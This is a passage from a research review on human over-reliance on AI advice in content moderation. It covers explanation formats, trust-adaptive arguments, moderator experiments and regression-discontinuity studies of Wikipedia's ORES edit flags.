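The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help even in large mazes, because following them took too much work. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

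A little algebra captures the main idea. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting wrong advice, and *c* the cost of checking it. Accepting advice unchecked loses *q* × *L* on average. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making when:

*c* < *q* × *L*

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, and a person would spend 60 seconds to avoid a mistake. Checking is worth up to 0.2 × 60 = 12 seconds. A small maze that takes five seconds to solve is therefore worth solving with or without an explanation, but for a large maze that takes 90 seconds, the person accepts the AI's answer. If the AI explains its answer to the large maze with a highlighted route that takes eight seconds to trace, the person will check it and catch the mistakes, but if the explanation is written directions that take 50 seconds to follow, the person will accept the answer unchecked.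 A larger reward increases the time a person would spend to avoid a mistake, so more effort becomes worthwhile.

The law-school explanations were less useful because checking an argument about a logic question takes nearly as much thought as answering the question. Highlighted words in a beer review show what supports the AI's answer, but the reader still has to read the rest to find what contradicts it. Anyone could add up the numbers in the apartment formula, but this only confirmed that the model had followed the formula. People still had to judge for themselves whether a third bathroom was worth $350,000.

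The meal experiment fits this explanation less well. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have checked the list against the picture fairly quickly, yet they followed most of its mistakes. Their incentive may have been too weak, as only the best performer in each batch received a bonus. But it is easy to explain results this way after the fact, when nobody has measured the effort or the perceived benefit. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance. They found no clear evidence that the highlighted route also helped in medium mazes, or that its effect in large ones depended on how much a person enjoys demanding mental work, though they had predicted both.

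A later experiment is consistent with the account. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust the settings of a virtual egg cooker, starting from an AI's recommendation. Explanations of which settings to change helped people succeed more often and in fewer attempts, without increasing the effort they reported. A chart, a list of rules and text written by GPT-4 worked about equally well. People had five attempts at each egg and saw the result every time, so testing the advice used up only one attempt. GPT-4 had to follow a fixed template, and the researchers checked its statements, so the experiment does not show how people respond to fluent explanations that are wrong.

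### Changing the explanation as trust changes

Language models can write a convincing argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether such arguments help more if people see them only when their trust in the AI is unusually high or low. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

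Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed people an argument for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text. The supporting arguments reduced under-reliance at low trust, and the reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance at high trust. Showing the same kind of text on every problem generally worked less well, and doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting arguments.

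Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the science test with 30 people in each group and advice from a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was high, people given reasons to doubt the advice accepted 42% of wrong answers, compared with 56% in the group without explanations. When trust was low, people given supporting arguments rejected 44% of right answers, compared with 65% in the group without explanations.

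In the experiment on supporting arguments, people who saw an argument also had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so the text may not account for all of the improvement. In a separate test, a ten-second pause without any text reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not help.

The method also requires people to rate their trust after every decision. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the history of right and wrong answers instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Estimating trust this way would be even harder in moderation, where the tool often has no information about whether its last flag was right.

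### What these tasks have that moderation lacks

The most important difference between these experiments and moderation is that the experimental tasks had an agreed right answer. A maze has one correct exit, and Bansal and colleagues kept only reviews whose meaning was clear. Two experienced moderators can disagree about whether a sarcastic reply breaks a civility rule without either having misread it. Moderators also seldom get the immediate feedback that people received in many of these experiments. They may never hear about a wrong removal, and an appeal shows only that the post's author objected.

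Some rules are nonetheless easy to check. If a forum bans phone numbers, highlighting the number lets a moderator confirm a violation in a second. When the rule is against arguing in bad faith, the moderator usually still has to read the thread, even with one sentence highlighted. If explanations help by reducing the effort of checking, the same kind of explanation should therefore help with some rules and not others, even on one forum.

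Sleep medicine is a closer comparison, because experts there often disagree. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings. Each worked through about twelve hours of data. An AI helped either from the start or as a check on work they had already done, and in some conditions it explained its suggestions.

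When the AI served as a later check, median performance at finding the disturbances was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the black box. Checking afterwards took longer than having help from the start, which most participants preferred. Seven of the eight were willing to use the system as it was or with minor changes.

Those gains were measured against the clinical standard used to train the AI. Anyone who follows such an AI will tend to move closer to that standard, whether or not it is right. The professionals also agreed with each other more when they had the AI's help, which could mean that they made fewer mistakes or that they made the same mistakes as the AI. A site would face the same problem if it judged its moderators against the labels used to train its scoring model.

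Mistakes are also distributed differently in moderation. The simulated advisers in these experiments had accuracies mostly between 64% and 84%. At the Wikipedia threshold of about 0.3, only around one in five flagged edits is damaging, so a patroller has good reason to check every flag before reverting. Only about 1% of unflagged edits are damaging. If catching a damaging edit is worth 60 seconds of effort, checking an unflagged one is worth just 0.6 seconds. A patroller is therefore likely to rely on the model most for unflagged edits, where an explanation attached to a flag cannot help.

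## Experiments on moderation tasks: which explanations help

Experiments in which people judge posts are closer to a moderator's work than experiments with mazes or apartment prices, but most use crowd workers instead of moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) instead tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat.

### Quoting the rule or tagging the words

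Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three displays. One showed only the post, another added the text of the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and the third tagged the words that broke the rule. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

Quoting the rule made no difference to speed (an estimated 0.02 seconds per post). The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average. At that rate, a moderator would finish 800 posts, about four hours' work, some 18 minutes sooner. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

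The quoted rule probably failed because these moderators already knew the policy. A quoted rule reads the same for every post that breaks it, so the moderator still has to find the offending words. A tag points to them and can be checked at a glance. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. Sixty percent said they had used the tags consistently, but only 8% said so of the quoted rules, which most had looked at only when in doubt.

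With the tags, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. The three who slowed down all had the tags in their first block of 800 posts, and one reported ignoring the tags. The posts came from a public research collection, and nearly half of the moderators said these posts differed from those they usually see, so moderators may have been slow in the first block whichever display they used. The researchers varied the order of the displays, so the average is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

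Calabrese and colleagues used explanatory tags made by people and planted errors among them, because the best available model for writing such tags, from 2022, scored only 53% on a combined measure of precision and recall. Of the posts in each display, 80% broke the rules and had a correct explanation, 10% broke the rules but had a wrong explanation, and 10% were harmless posts presented as violations. Moderators complained about the errors they noticed. A current language model might tag posts much better than the 2022 model, but the time it saved would still depend on how often moderators found it to be right.

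People can also work faster by checking less, so saving time doesn't show that they relied on a score appropriately. The harmless posts test this best, because a moderator who simply followed the tags would have removed them. Accuracy on those posts did not change significantly. Each display had about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, enough to detect a drop of more than about three percentage points, so the tags probably did not cause much extra over-reliance.

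That finding covers only the effect of adding tags to a flag, because even the plain display told moderators that someone had reported the post as potentially harmful. Nine in ten of those reports were also correct. On Wikipedia, most edits flagged at a threshold of 0.3 are harmless, so moderators would see misleading tags much more often.

### When tags improve accuracy

A year later, in *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) reported that tags did make people more accurate. They call their 100 participants moderators, but recruited them through the crowd-work site Clickworker and selected for a mix of ages, genders and English-speaking countries. Five senior moderators had chosen the posts, keeping only those on which at least four agreed. Each participant judged whether about 63 posts were hate speech.

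The experiment compared seven displays. Some tagged the intent of a phrase, such as a threat or a derogatory remark, and others tagged the group it mentioned. A model trained on examples tagged by GPT-4o placed the tags. Other displays showed a classifier's probability. Each kind of help also had a version with random tags or probabilities.

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
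| Post only | 67% | 27 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 40 |
| Classifier's probability | 71% | 32 |
| Random probability | 67% | 34 |

Highlighting with random tags did not improve accuracy, so the benefit came from the content of the intent tags. People with intent tags were also nine percentage points more accurate than the classifier, which was right on 70% of the posts. The paper's headline gain of 12.9% is this difference divided by 70.

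Participants could tell useful tags from random ones, rating the intent tags 3.81 out of 5 for helpfulness on average and the random tags 2.69, but they could not tell real probabilities from random ones. When asked how certain the model seemed, they gave 3.08 for the real probabilities and 3.12 for the random ones. Readers can check a tag against the words in a post, but nothing in the post shows whether 0.8 is the right probability. Moderators therefore need an audit to find out whether a site's probabilities are meaningful, since they are unlikely to learn this from seeing the numbers as they work.

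Tags improved accuracy here and not at Snapchat because the crowd workers had more to learn from them. Unaided, the crowd workers were right 67% of the time, while the Snapchat moderators ranged from 73% to 92%. The posts also came from a collection built around implicit hate speech, where the hostile meaning is easy to miss. The effect on speed fits this explanation. The professionals already knew what to look for, and tags helped them find it faster. The crowd workers took six seconds longer with intent tags than without, perhaps because the tags gave them something new to consider.

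The studies also used different answer keys. Calabrese and colleagues scored professionals against labels from crowd workers, so a moderator who applied Snapchat's policy correctly could still be marked wrong, which would make an improvement in accuracy harder to detect. Carvallo and colleagues scored crowd workers on posts on which senior moderators had agreed.

Alternatively, the intent tags may have given away the answer. Tagging a phrase "threat" comes close to labelling the post harmful, and if the model left most harmless posts untagged, people could have scored well by looking for tags without reading closely. This would not have worked at Snapchat, because the harmless posts had tags too. In *HateBuffer*, an experiment on softening the wording of hateful comments, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise marked key words in harmless comments as well as hateful ones, so that participants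 could not use the marks as a shortcut.

The group tags barely helped, since knowing that a post mentions immigrants doesn't show whether it attacks them. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) found the same in *BiasX* when they told crowd workers only which group a post might target. This label of one or two words added about four seconds to each judgement without improving accuracy. Of the workers who saw it, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who got a full explanation. A label that raises a suspicion without explaining it may be worse than no label.

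### Written explanations, right and wrong

Zhang and colleagues assigned 454 crowd workers to see no explanation, only the targeted group, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or one that the researchers had written. The full explanations were short sentences that stated what a post implied about a group, or why an aggressive-sounding post was harmless. For example, the explanation for a complaint about the weather that included a swear word might be that it "uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

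Everyone judged the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, and a toxicity classifier had misclassified the other 20, half of which were subtly toxic and half of which were harmless but looked toxic. The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by about seven percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and eight on the harmless ones that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts.

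The gap makes sense because GPT-3.5 explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. Without help, 60% of people failed to flag a post that relied on a stereotype about transgender people. GPT-3.5's correct explanation raised the share who flagged it by about 20 percentage points, slightly more than the researchers' own explanation did. But GPT-3.5 wrongly explained another subtly toxic post as harmless, and the share who judged that post correctly fell from 55% to 40%.

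People's opinions of the two sets of explanations were nearly the same despite this difference in quality. In the GPT-3.5 group, 77% agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of those who saw the researchers' versions. A site could not have identified the better explanations by surveying its moderators.

Both kinds of explanation raised the median time per post from about 11 seconds to 15. The extra time may be worthwhile on difficult posts, but on easy ones people were right at least 97% of the time with either kind, so there was little room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only for hard cases. The tool would then need a way to recognise them, but the posts in this study counted as hard because a classifier had got them wrong.

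The answer key also came from the researchers' definition of toxicity. More liberal participants scored higher on every type of post. They may have been better at noticing prejudice, or they may have agreed more with the researchers about what counts as prejudice. Comparing responses with a single answer key cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested how far a one-sided argument can sway people. For each of 100 tweets, they had GPT-3 argue that the tweet was hateful and, separately, that it was not. 2,400 American crowd workers rated how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

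| Argument shown | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| That the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| That it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

An argument that a normal tweet was hateful moved its rating more than halfway towards the average for hateful tweets. Arguing that a hateful tweet was harmless was almost as effective. Even when GPT-3 described the context of a normal tweet without being asked for a verdict, the average rating fell to 2.82, although many of these descriptions only restated the tweet.

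Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets, but this result is harder to interpret. Each display had different raters, three per tweet, and the researchers counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority differed from the majority among people who saw no explanation. Two panels of three can easily disagree by chance, especially here, where half of the tweets were chosen because earlier annotators were split on them. If 75% of all raters would call a tweet hateful, a panel of three will have a hateful majority 84% of the time, and two such panels will disagree about 26% of the time even if neither sees an explanation. The shift in average ratings is therefore better evidence that the arguments were persuasive, though it does not show that any individual changed their mind.

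### Arguments on both sides

Showing the arguments for and against together almost completely cancelled the shift in ratings, but verdicts still changed, at least when the arguments were short. Longer arguments that went through the tweet step by step led to fewer changed verdicts, but each pair averaged 173 words, more than a patroller who spends six seconds on an edit would read. Of the 300 people who saw a longer pair, 69 did not scroll to the end, and some of them may have read only the case for calling the tweet hateful, since it came first. Excluding those 69 reduced the number of changed verdicts further.

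People who report posts have more time. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a user who reports illegal content has to explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to go through an invented feed of 12 posts and choose the provision of German law that each of the two illegal posts broke. A third had no help. Another third saw one provision suggested by a language model, with a short justification. The rest saw the model's points for and against several provisions, without a suggestion.

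The researchers made the model's help right on one illegal post and wrong on the other. When it was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw pros and cons. The list of pros and cons also gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments, but people still had to compare it with the others before choosing.

The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. These errors did the most harm to people who saw a single suggestion. Most people could tell when a suggestion had nothing to do with the post.

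When the model was right, 87% of people with a single suggestion chose correctly, against 82% with pros and cons. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the better format depends on the share of cases the model gets right, *a*. The expected accuracy is 0.87*a* + 0.46(1 − *a*) with a single suggestion and 0.82*a* + 0.74(1 − *a*) with pros and cons. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.85, so pros and cons would be better for any model that is right less often. The median decision took 236 seconds with pros and cons and 204 seconds with a single suggestion.

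Comparing arguments did not help people justify their choices. Two trained coders rated participants' written reasons and found no reliable difference between the three groups. Comparing arguments also did not make people more restrained. When the wrong provision was too broad, 92% of those who had seen pros and cons asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81% of those who had seen one suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

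The researchers excluded participants who reported any of the ten harmless posts, so the results concern only which law a post breaks. Moderators usually have to decide first whether it breaks any law. The ratings in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that pros and cons might help with that decision too, but in the law-school experiment by Bansal and colleagues, showing the case for a second answer did not significantly improve overall accuracy. One difference is that Bansal and colleagues still showed the AI's preferred answer, so people could default to it.

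### Highlighted words and softened words

Highlights are quicker to read than an argument, and software can generate them for any classifier by estimating how much each word contributed to the score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined such highlights for a model that detects toxic comments. On correctly classified comments, the highlights fell on insults and emotional language, as a person would expect. On harmless comments that the model had flagged, they sometimes fell on a single swear word or political term.

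A highlight like this can show a moderator that a flag is wrong, but the moderator may instead take the swear word as confirmation and remove the comment. *Beyond Accuracy* looked only at the highlights, not at how people used them.

Interviews from the HateBuffer experiment make that mistake seem plausible. Park and colleagues asked 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, to decide whether to keep or delete 100 Korean news comments. A control group saw the comments as written, with targets highlighted and offensive phrases underlined. Many participants who could see the original wording said they looked for explicit language, and one described focusing on the underlined words. Some people who saw milder paraphrases instead of the offensive phrases said they judged the comment as a whole.

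The experiment was designed to protect moderators from distress, and it included no explanations of scores. One group saw comments with the target hidden, another saw the paraphrases, and a third saw both changes but could click to reveal the original. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. The two groups that saw paraphrases caught 67% and 71% of the hateful comments, compared with 62% in the control group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real rise or fall in accuracy of ten percentage points.

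Softening the words led participants to rate the hateful comments as less severe, but did not make them noticeably less willing to delete the comments. The groups with paraphrases took about 25 minutes to get through the 100 comments, while the control group took 18. Three-quarters of the people who rated the paraphrasing feature said it protected their well-being, yet questionnaires before and after the task found no difference between the groups in mood or fatigue. As with the explanations by GPT-3.5, participants' opinions of the tool were a poor guide to its effect on them.

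### An explanation that matches the model's votes

Some researchers have worked first on making explanations faithful, leaving their effect on moderators for later. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built a system for moderating Reddit comments that combines several small language models. In one version, each model is trained on removals from one community, such as r/science. In the other, each specialises in one type of violation, such as incivility or spam. The system chooses the models most relevant to a comment and uses their votes to decide whether to remove it.

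GPT-4o then turns the record of the votes into a short summary for the moderator. In the paper's example, the summary recommends review for hate speech, notes low agreement among the models, and names the civility model as the most relevant. The moderator can open the full record for more detail.

The researchers checked 120 of these summaries by hand, four from each of 30 communities, and all matched the record, so the true failure rate is probably below 2.5%. This is a stronger check of fidelity than most explanations get, but it covers only the step from the votes to the summary. The record contains each model's vote and confidence, but not the reason for the vote. GPT-4o also picks out phrases that might be the problem, but these are its own guesses. If the civility model voted to remove a comment because of its sarcastic tone, GPT-4o could highlight an insult elsewhere in the comment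 and the summary would still match the votes.

Goyal and colleagues did not test whether the summaries change moderators' decisions, trust or speed, which they list as a limitation. The most promising part to test may be the note about agreement. If the models disagree mostly on comments that the system gets wrong, moderators could use the note to choose which decisions to check. The note would be less useful if one model usually decided the result regardless of the others. Under one of the system's two methods for weighting the models, a single model has more than half of the weight in about 70% of cases.

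### Choosing in advance where the model decides

If a model explains every decision, moderators have to spend time on every post. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had people decide beforehand which comments a model could handle. They had once run a version of their toxicity model on a subreddit, and its moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

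In conditional delegation, a person writes rules for where to trust the model. Reddit moderators already write keyword rules for AutoModerator, a tool that can report every comment containing a given word. A delegation rule reports a comment only if it contains the word and the model predicts that it is toxic.

Suppose a word appears in 400 comments, 100 of them toxic. An AutoModerator rule that reports all 400 has a precision of 25%. If the model marks 90 of them as toxic and is right about 72, a delegation rule that reports only those 90 has a precision of 80%, even if the model is right only half the time on comments in general. On Wikipedia comments, even "you", which would be hopeless as an AutoModerator rule, made a good delegation rule because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

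The researchers recruited 240 crowd workers and asked each to write at least ten rules. Participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it, but they had no figures for the model's accuracy. One group wrote ordinary keyword rules without a model. The other three groups wrote delegation rules. The first of these saw the model's predictions, the second also saw the deciding words highlighted, and the third saw both plus a list of the 15 words that most often influenced the model. Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which did not.

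On both sites, the model was more precise when it followed people's delegation rules than when it worked alone. Delegation also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was too weak. Even when the model reported only the Reddit comments it was most confident about, two in five were harmless. Choosing where to use a model can avoid some of its mistakes, but on unfamiliar content there may be few areas where it does well.

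Explanations did not improve the rules. The list of influential words helped people write them faster, mainly by suggesting words to use. On Reddit, however, people who had the list produced less precise sets of rules than people who worked without a model. Lai and colleagues suspect that the list led people to choose common words on which the model did poorly, including a swear word that Reddit users often put in harmless comments. This may not fully explain the lower precision, because 59% of the people who saw only predictions also chose that word, the same share as in the group with the list.

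Delegation fits the argument that a model's good record justifies relying on it only for the kinds of post that someone has checked. In this experiment, people checked by browsing search results. A forum could check more reliably by randomly sampling 50 of the comments each rule would report, and keeping the rule only if enough of them broke the forum's own standards. It would still need another way to find violations that contain none of the chosen words, since delegation rules don't cover those comments.

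### What makes ordinary users trust a classifier

Letting people influence a system can also change how they feel about it. In *interactive transparency*, users see how a classifier works and can suggest changes to it. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) reports an online experiment on this with 676 participants, who saw decisions about posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts. The researchers varied whether the post had been flagged and whether participants believed that an AI, a person or both had made the decision. Some participants got no explanation of how the classification worked, some got one, and some could also give feedback.

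Overall, participants trusted AI as much as human moderators, though this depended on which general ideas about machines came to mind. People who think of machines as impartial would presumably react differently from those who think machines cannot understand context. Being able to give feedback raised trust by giving people a greater sense of control.

The participants were users judging someone else's decision, with no queue to clear and no responsibility for a wrong removal. Moderators can already overrule a score, so a feedback form might add little to their sense of control. The study also measured trust, not reliance.

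Trust that comes from a sense of control may not be warranted, either. As Jacovi and colleagues use the term, warranted trust would fall if the classifier got worse. A feedback form could make people feel just as much in control whether the classifier improved, got worse or their suggestions had no effect. The crowd workers who wrote delegation rules had a different kind of control, because their choices determined which comments the model could report, and the researchers could measure whether those choices made the reports more accurate.

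## Natural experiments: how scores and flags change decisions

Participants in an experiment judge every post they are shown, but moderators on a working site can skip an item, leave it to a colleague or fail to notice its flag. To learn how scores affect decisions under those conditions, researchers look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule gives similar cases different treatment. Two studies use the thresholds at which Wikipedia's software flags edits, and a third uses a software fault that showed child-welfare workers the wrong risk scores.

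### ORES and its coloured flags

Both Wikipedia studies concern ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service), the scoring service that Halfaker and Geiger described. Its "damaging" model combines many small decision trees. Developers trained a version for each language on edits that volunteers had labelled and on established editors' edits, which they assumed were harmless.

Patrollers see the results through RCFilters (Recent Changes filters). This tool puts a coloured mark beside an edit in the list of recent changes and on watchlists, which list the pages an editor has chosen to follow. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging".

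A rule about error rates sets each threshold. The default rules appear in a bug report, Wikimedia Phabricator's *fiwiki RC filters classify all edits as 'very likely bad faith'* (2023). The yellow flag marks as few edits as possible while catching at least 90% of damaging ones. The orange and red flags catch as many damaging edits as possible while keeping precision at or above a minimum, which is 60% for orange and 90% for red. The scores that satisfy these rules differ between languages, and Wikimedia has changed them over time, partly in response to editors' feedback.

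According to *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021), the software shows only the orange and red flags by default, and patrollers have to switch on the yellow flags themselves.

A sensible rule can produce a useless flag if the model is weak. On Finnish Wikipedia, the companion model for detecting bad faith could meet the 90% rule only with a threshold of 0. The "maybe bad faith" flag therefore applied to almost every edit, although only 3.3% of edits in the test data were in bad faith.

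### What has replaced ORES

Wikimedia planned to move the service behind ORES to a newer system, Lift Wing, by the end of September 2023. Lift Wing still runs the old models, but Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* offers tool developers a newer family of models, Revert Risk, as a replacement. The old models covered only about 33 of some 330 Wikipedia editions.

The filters use a version of Revert Risk that works in any language, separate from the multilingual model of Trokhymovych and colleagues. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* (2023) describes the initial plan to have one flag instead of three, at a score of 0.95 on every edition. By 2025, Wikimedia was calculating a separate threshold for each edition so that the filter would flag 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. Thai Wikipedia's threshold was 0.708, and Wikimedia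 Phabricator's *Enable revertrisk filters in thwiki* (2025) records the filter's introduction there that December.

Flags under the same 15% rule mean very different things on different Wikipedias. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* (2025) reports that editors had reverted 17,698 of the 64,867 Thai edits that scored above the threshold, or 27%. On Urdu Wikipedia, where reverts are rare, they had reverted only 1,219 of 126,258, or about 1%. A patroller who moved from the Thai edition to the Urdu one and kept the same habits would be wrong far more often.

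A project description on Wikimedia Phabricator predicts that moderators with access to a new dashboard will patrol more edits because of the new filter. Counting patrols would show whether moderators use the tool, but not whether it improves their decisions.

### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

Flagged edits are worse than unflagged ones on average, so patrollers would revert them more often even if nobody could see the flags. A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing only edits whose scores are close to the flagging threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, an edit scored 0.601 gets a flag and one scored 0.599 does not, although the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. If patrollers revert edits just above the threshold much more often than those just below it, the flag is the likely cause.

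TeBlunthuis and colleagues used edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold. Quality still varies a little within that range, so they fitted a separate slope on each side:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d + τ × F + c × d × F*

Here *p* is the probability that someone reverts the edit, *d* is the distance between its score and the threshold, and *F* is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 for an unflagged one. The baseline *a* differs between language editions, *b* is the slope below the threshold, and *c* is the change in slope above it. The effect of the flag is *τ*, the jump at the threshold.

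Because the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, a flag multiplies the odds of a revert by *e* to the power *τ*. TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimated *τ* at 1.23 for the yellow flag, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. An edit with a 5.6% chance of being reverted has odds of about 0.06. The yellow flag raises those odds to about 0.2, or a chance of about 17%.

The method assumes that editors cannot arrange to score just below a threshold, and few vandals would go to that trouble. It also assumes that nothing else changes at the same score, which is doubtful for the red flag because some editions have bots that automatically revert edits above that threshold. Part of the jump there may therefore come from bots rather than human decisions.

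### How much a flag raises reverts

TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author restored an earlier version of the page within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia just below and just above each threshold.

| Flag | All editors | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
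|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow ("maybe") | 5.6% → 17% | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% |
| Orange ("likely") | 25% → 47% | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% |
| Red ("very likely") | 73% → 80% | – | – |

The yellow and orange flags had a larger effect on edits by registered editors. Unregistered editors appeared in the list under an IP address, which patrollers treat as a warning sign, so their edits already got a lot of scrutiny. At the orange threshold, the gap between the two groups shrank from 18 percentage points to about six. The red flag had a slightly larger effect on edits by unregistered editors.

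Despite the narrower gap, patrollers may still treat edits of equal quality unequally. In a blog post also titled *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis says that ORES tended to greatly overestimate the chance that an unregistered editor's edit was damaging. An unregistered editor's edit is therefore probably better than a registered editor's edit with the same score, and patrollers who revert both equally often are being harder on the unregistered editor.

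Another sign of experience, having a user page, gave the opposite result. A user page is Wikipedia's equivalent of a profile, and the names of registered editors without one appear in red in the list. At the yellow threshold, the chance of a revert rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without user pages, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with them. The flag widened the gap between the two groups, perhaps because patrollers took the flag and the red name as two signs of the same problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also suggest that editors without user pages may not have attracted extra suspicion in the first place. They found no clear difference at the higher thresholds, where few editors had user pages.

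The overall figure for the yellow flag is hard to reconcile with the figures for the two groups in the table. Reverts rose by about 11.5 percentage points for all editors, but by only 5.7 points for unregistered editors and 9.7 for registered ones, and an average of the two groups should lie between them. The mix of editors may have changed at the threshold, which would undermine the comparison, or the separately fitted models may have weighted the language editions differently. Either way, the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

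These estimates also apply only to edits near a threshold, so they do not show whether patrollers reverted more edits in total after Wikipedia introduced the flags. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare the periods before and after, but reverts varied too much over time.

### Whether the extra reverts were mistakes

To look for mistaken reverts, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the share that a third person later undid. For unregistered editors, this share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. They found no clear change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for registered editors without user pages.

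TeBlunthuis and colleagues take this as evidence that flags reduce the false positive rate, the share of good edits that patrollers revert. But they measure the share of reverts that third parties undo, and flags also increase the number of reverts. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the orange threshold, patrollers revert about 335, and third parties undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above it, patrollers revert 502 and third parties undo about 14. By this measure, a smaller share of reverts appears mistaken, but more authors have an edit wrongly reverted.

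The 167 extra reverts do not look especially careless. They add about four undone reverts, a rate of roughly 2.3%, compared with 3.08% for reverts of unflagged edits.

But an undone revert is an imperfect sign of error. Many wrong reverts must go uncorrected because nobody else notices them, especially when the author is a newcomer who does not complain. In an edit war, the person who undoes a revert may be the one who is wrong. Someone deciding whether to undo a revert may also have seen the flag. If the flag makes them more suspicious of the edit, they could be less willing to defend it, and the share of undone reverts would fall even if patrollers were making more mistakes.

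### A second study with much smaller effects

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same method to about four million edits from 17 language editions to test whether the effect depended on an edition's size and on how many people were active on a page. They classed editions with fewer than 100,000 new edits a month as small and those with more than 500,000 as large.

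Overall, they found far smaller effects than the first study did. The table shows how much each flag multiplied the odds of a revert, where 1 means no effect.

| Flag | TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Wang and Zhu, all editions | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3.4 | 1.02 | 3.5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Orange | 2.7 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Red | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.26 |

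In small editions, the yellow flag more than tripled the odds of a revert. The increase was only 2.4 percentage points, because patrollers there rarely revert edits with such low scores. In large editions, the red flag had the clearest effect, about 3.6 points. Wang and Zhu conclude that large communities use the flags to find the worst edits quickly, while small ones try to catch anything that might be damaging.

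That is plausible, since a small community has few enough edits that it can check the doubtful ones. But in small editions, edits just below the yellow threshold were less likely to be reverted the higher their score, which suggests that the model worked poorly there. A fitted line that slopes downwards towards the threshold can also make the jump look larger than it is.

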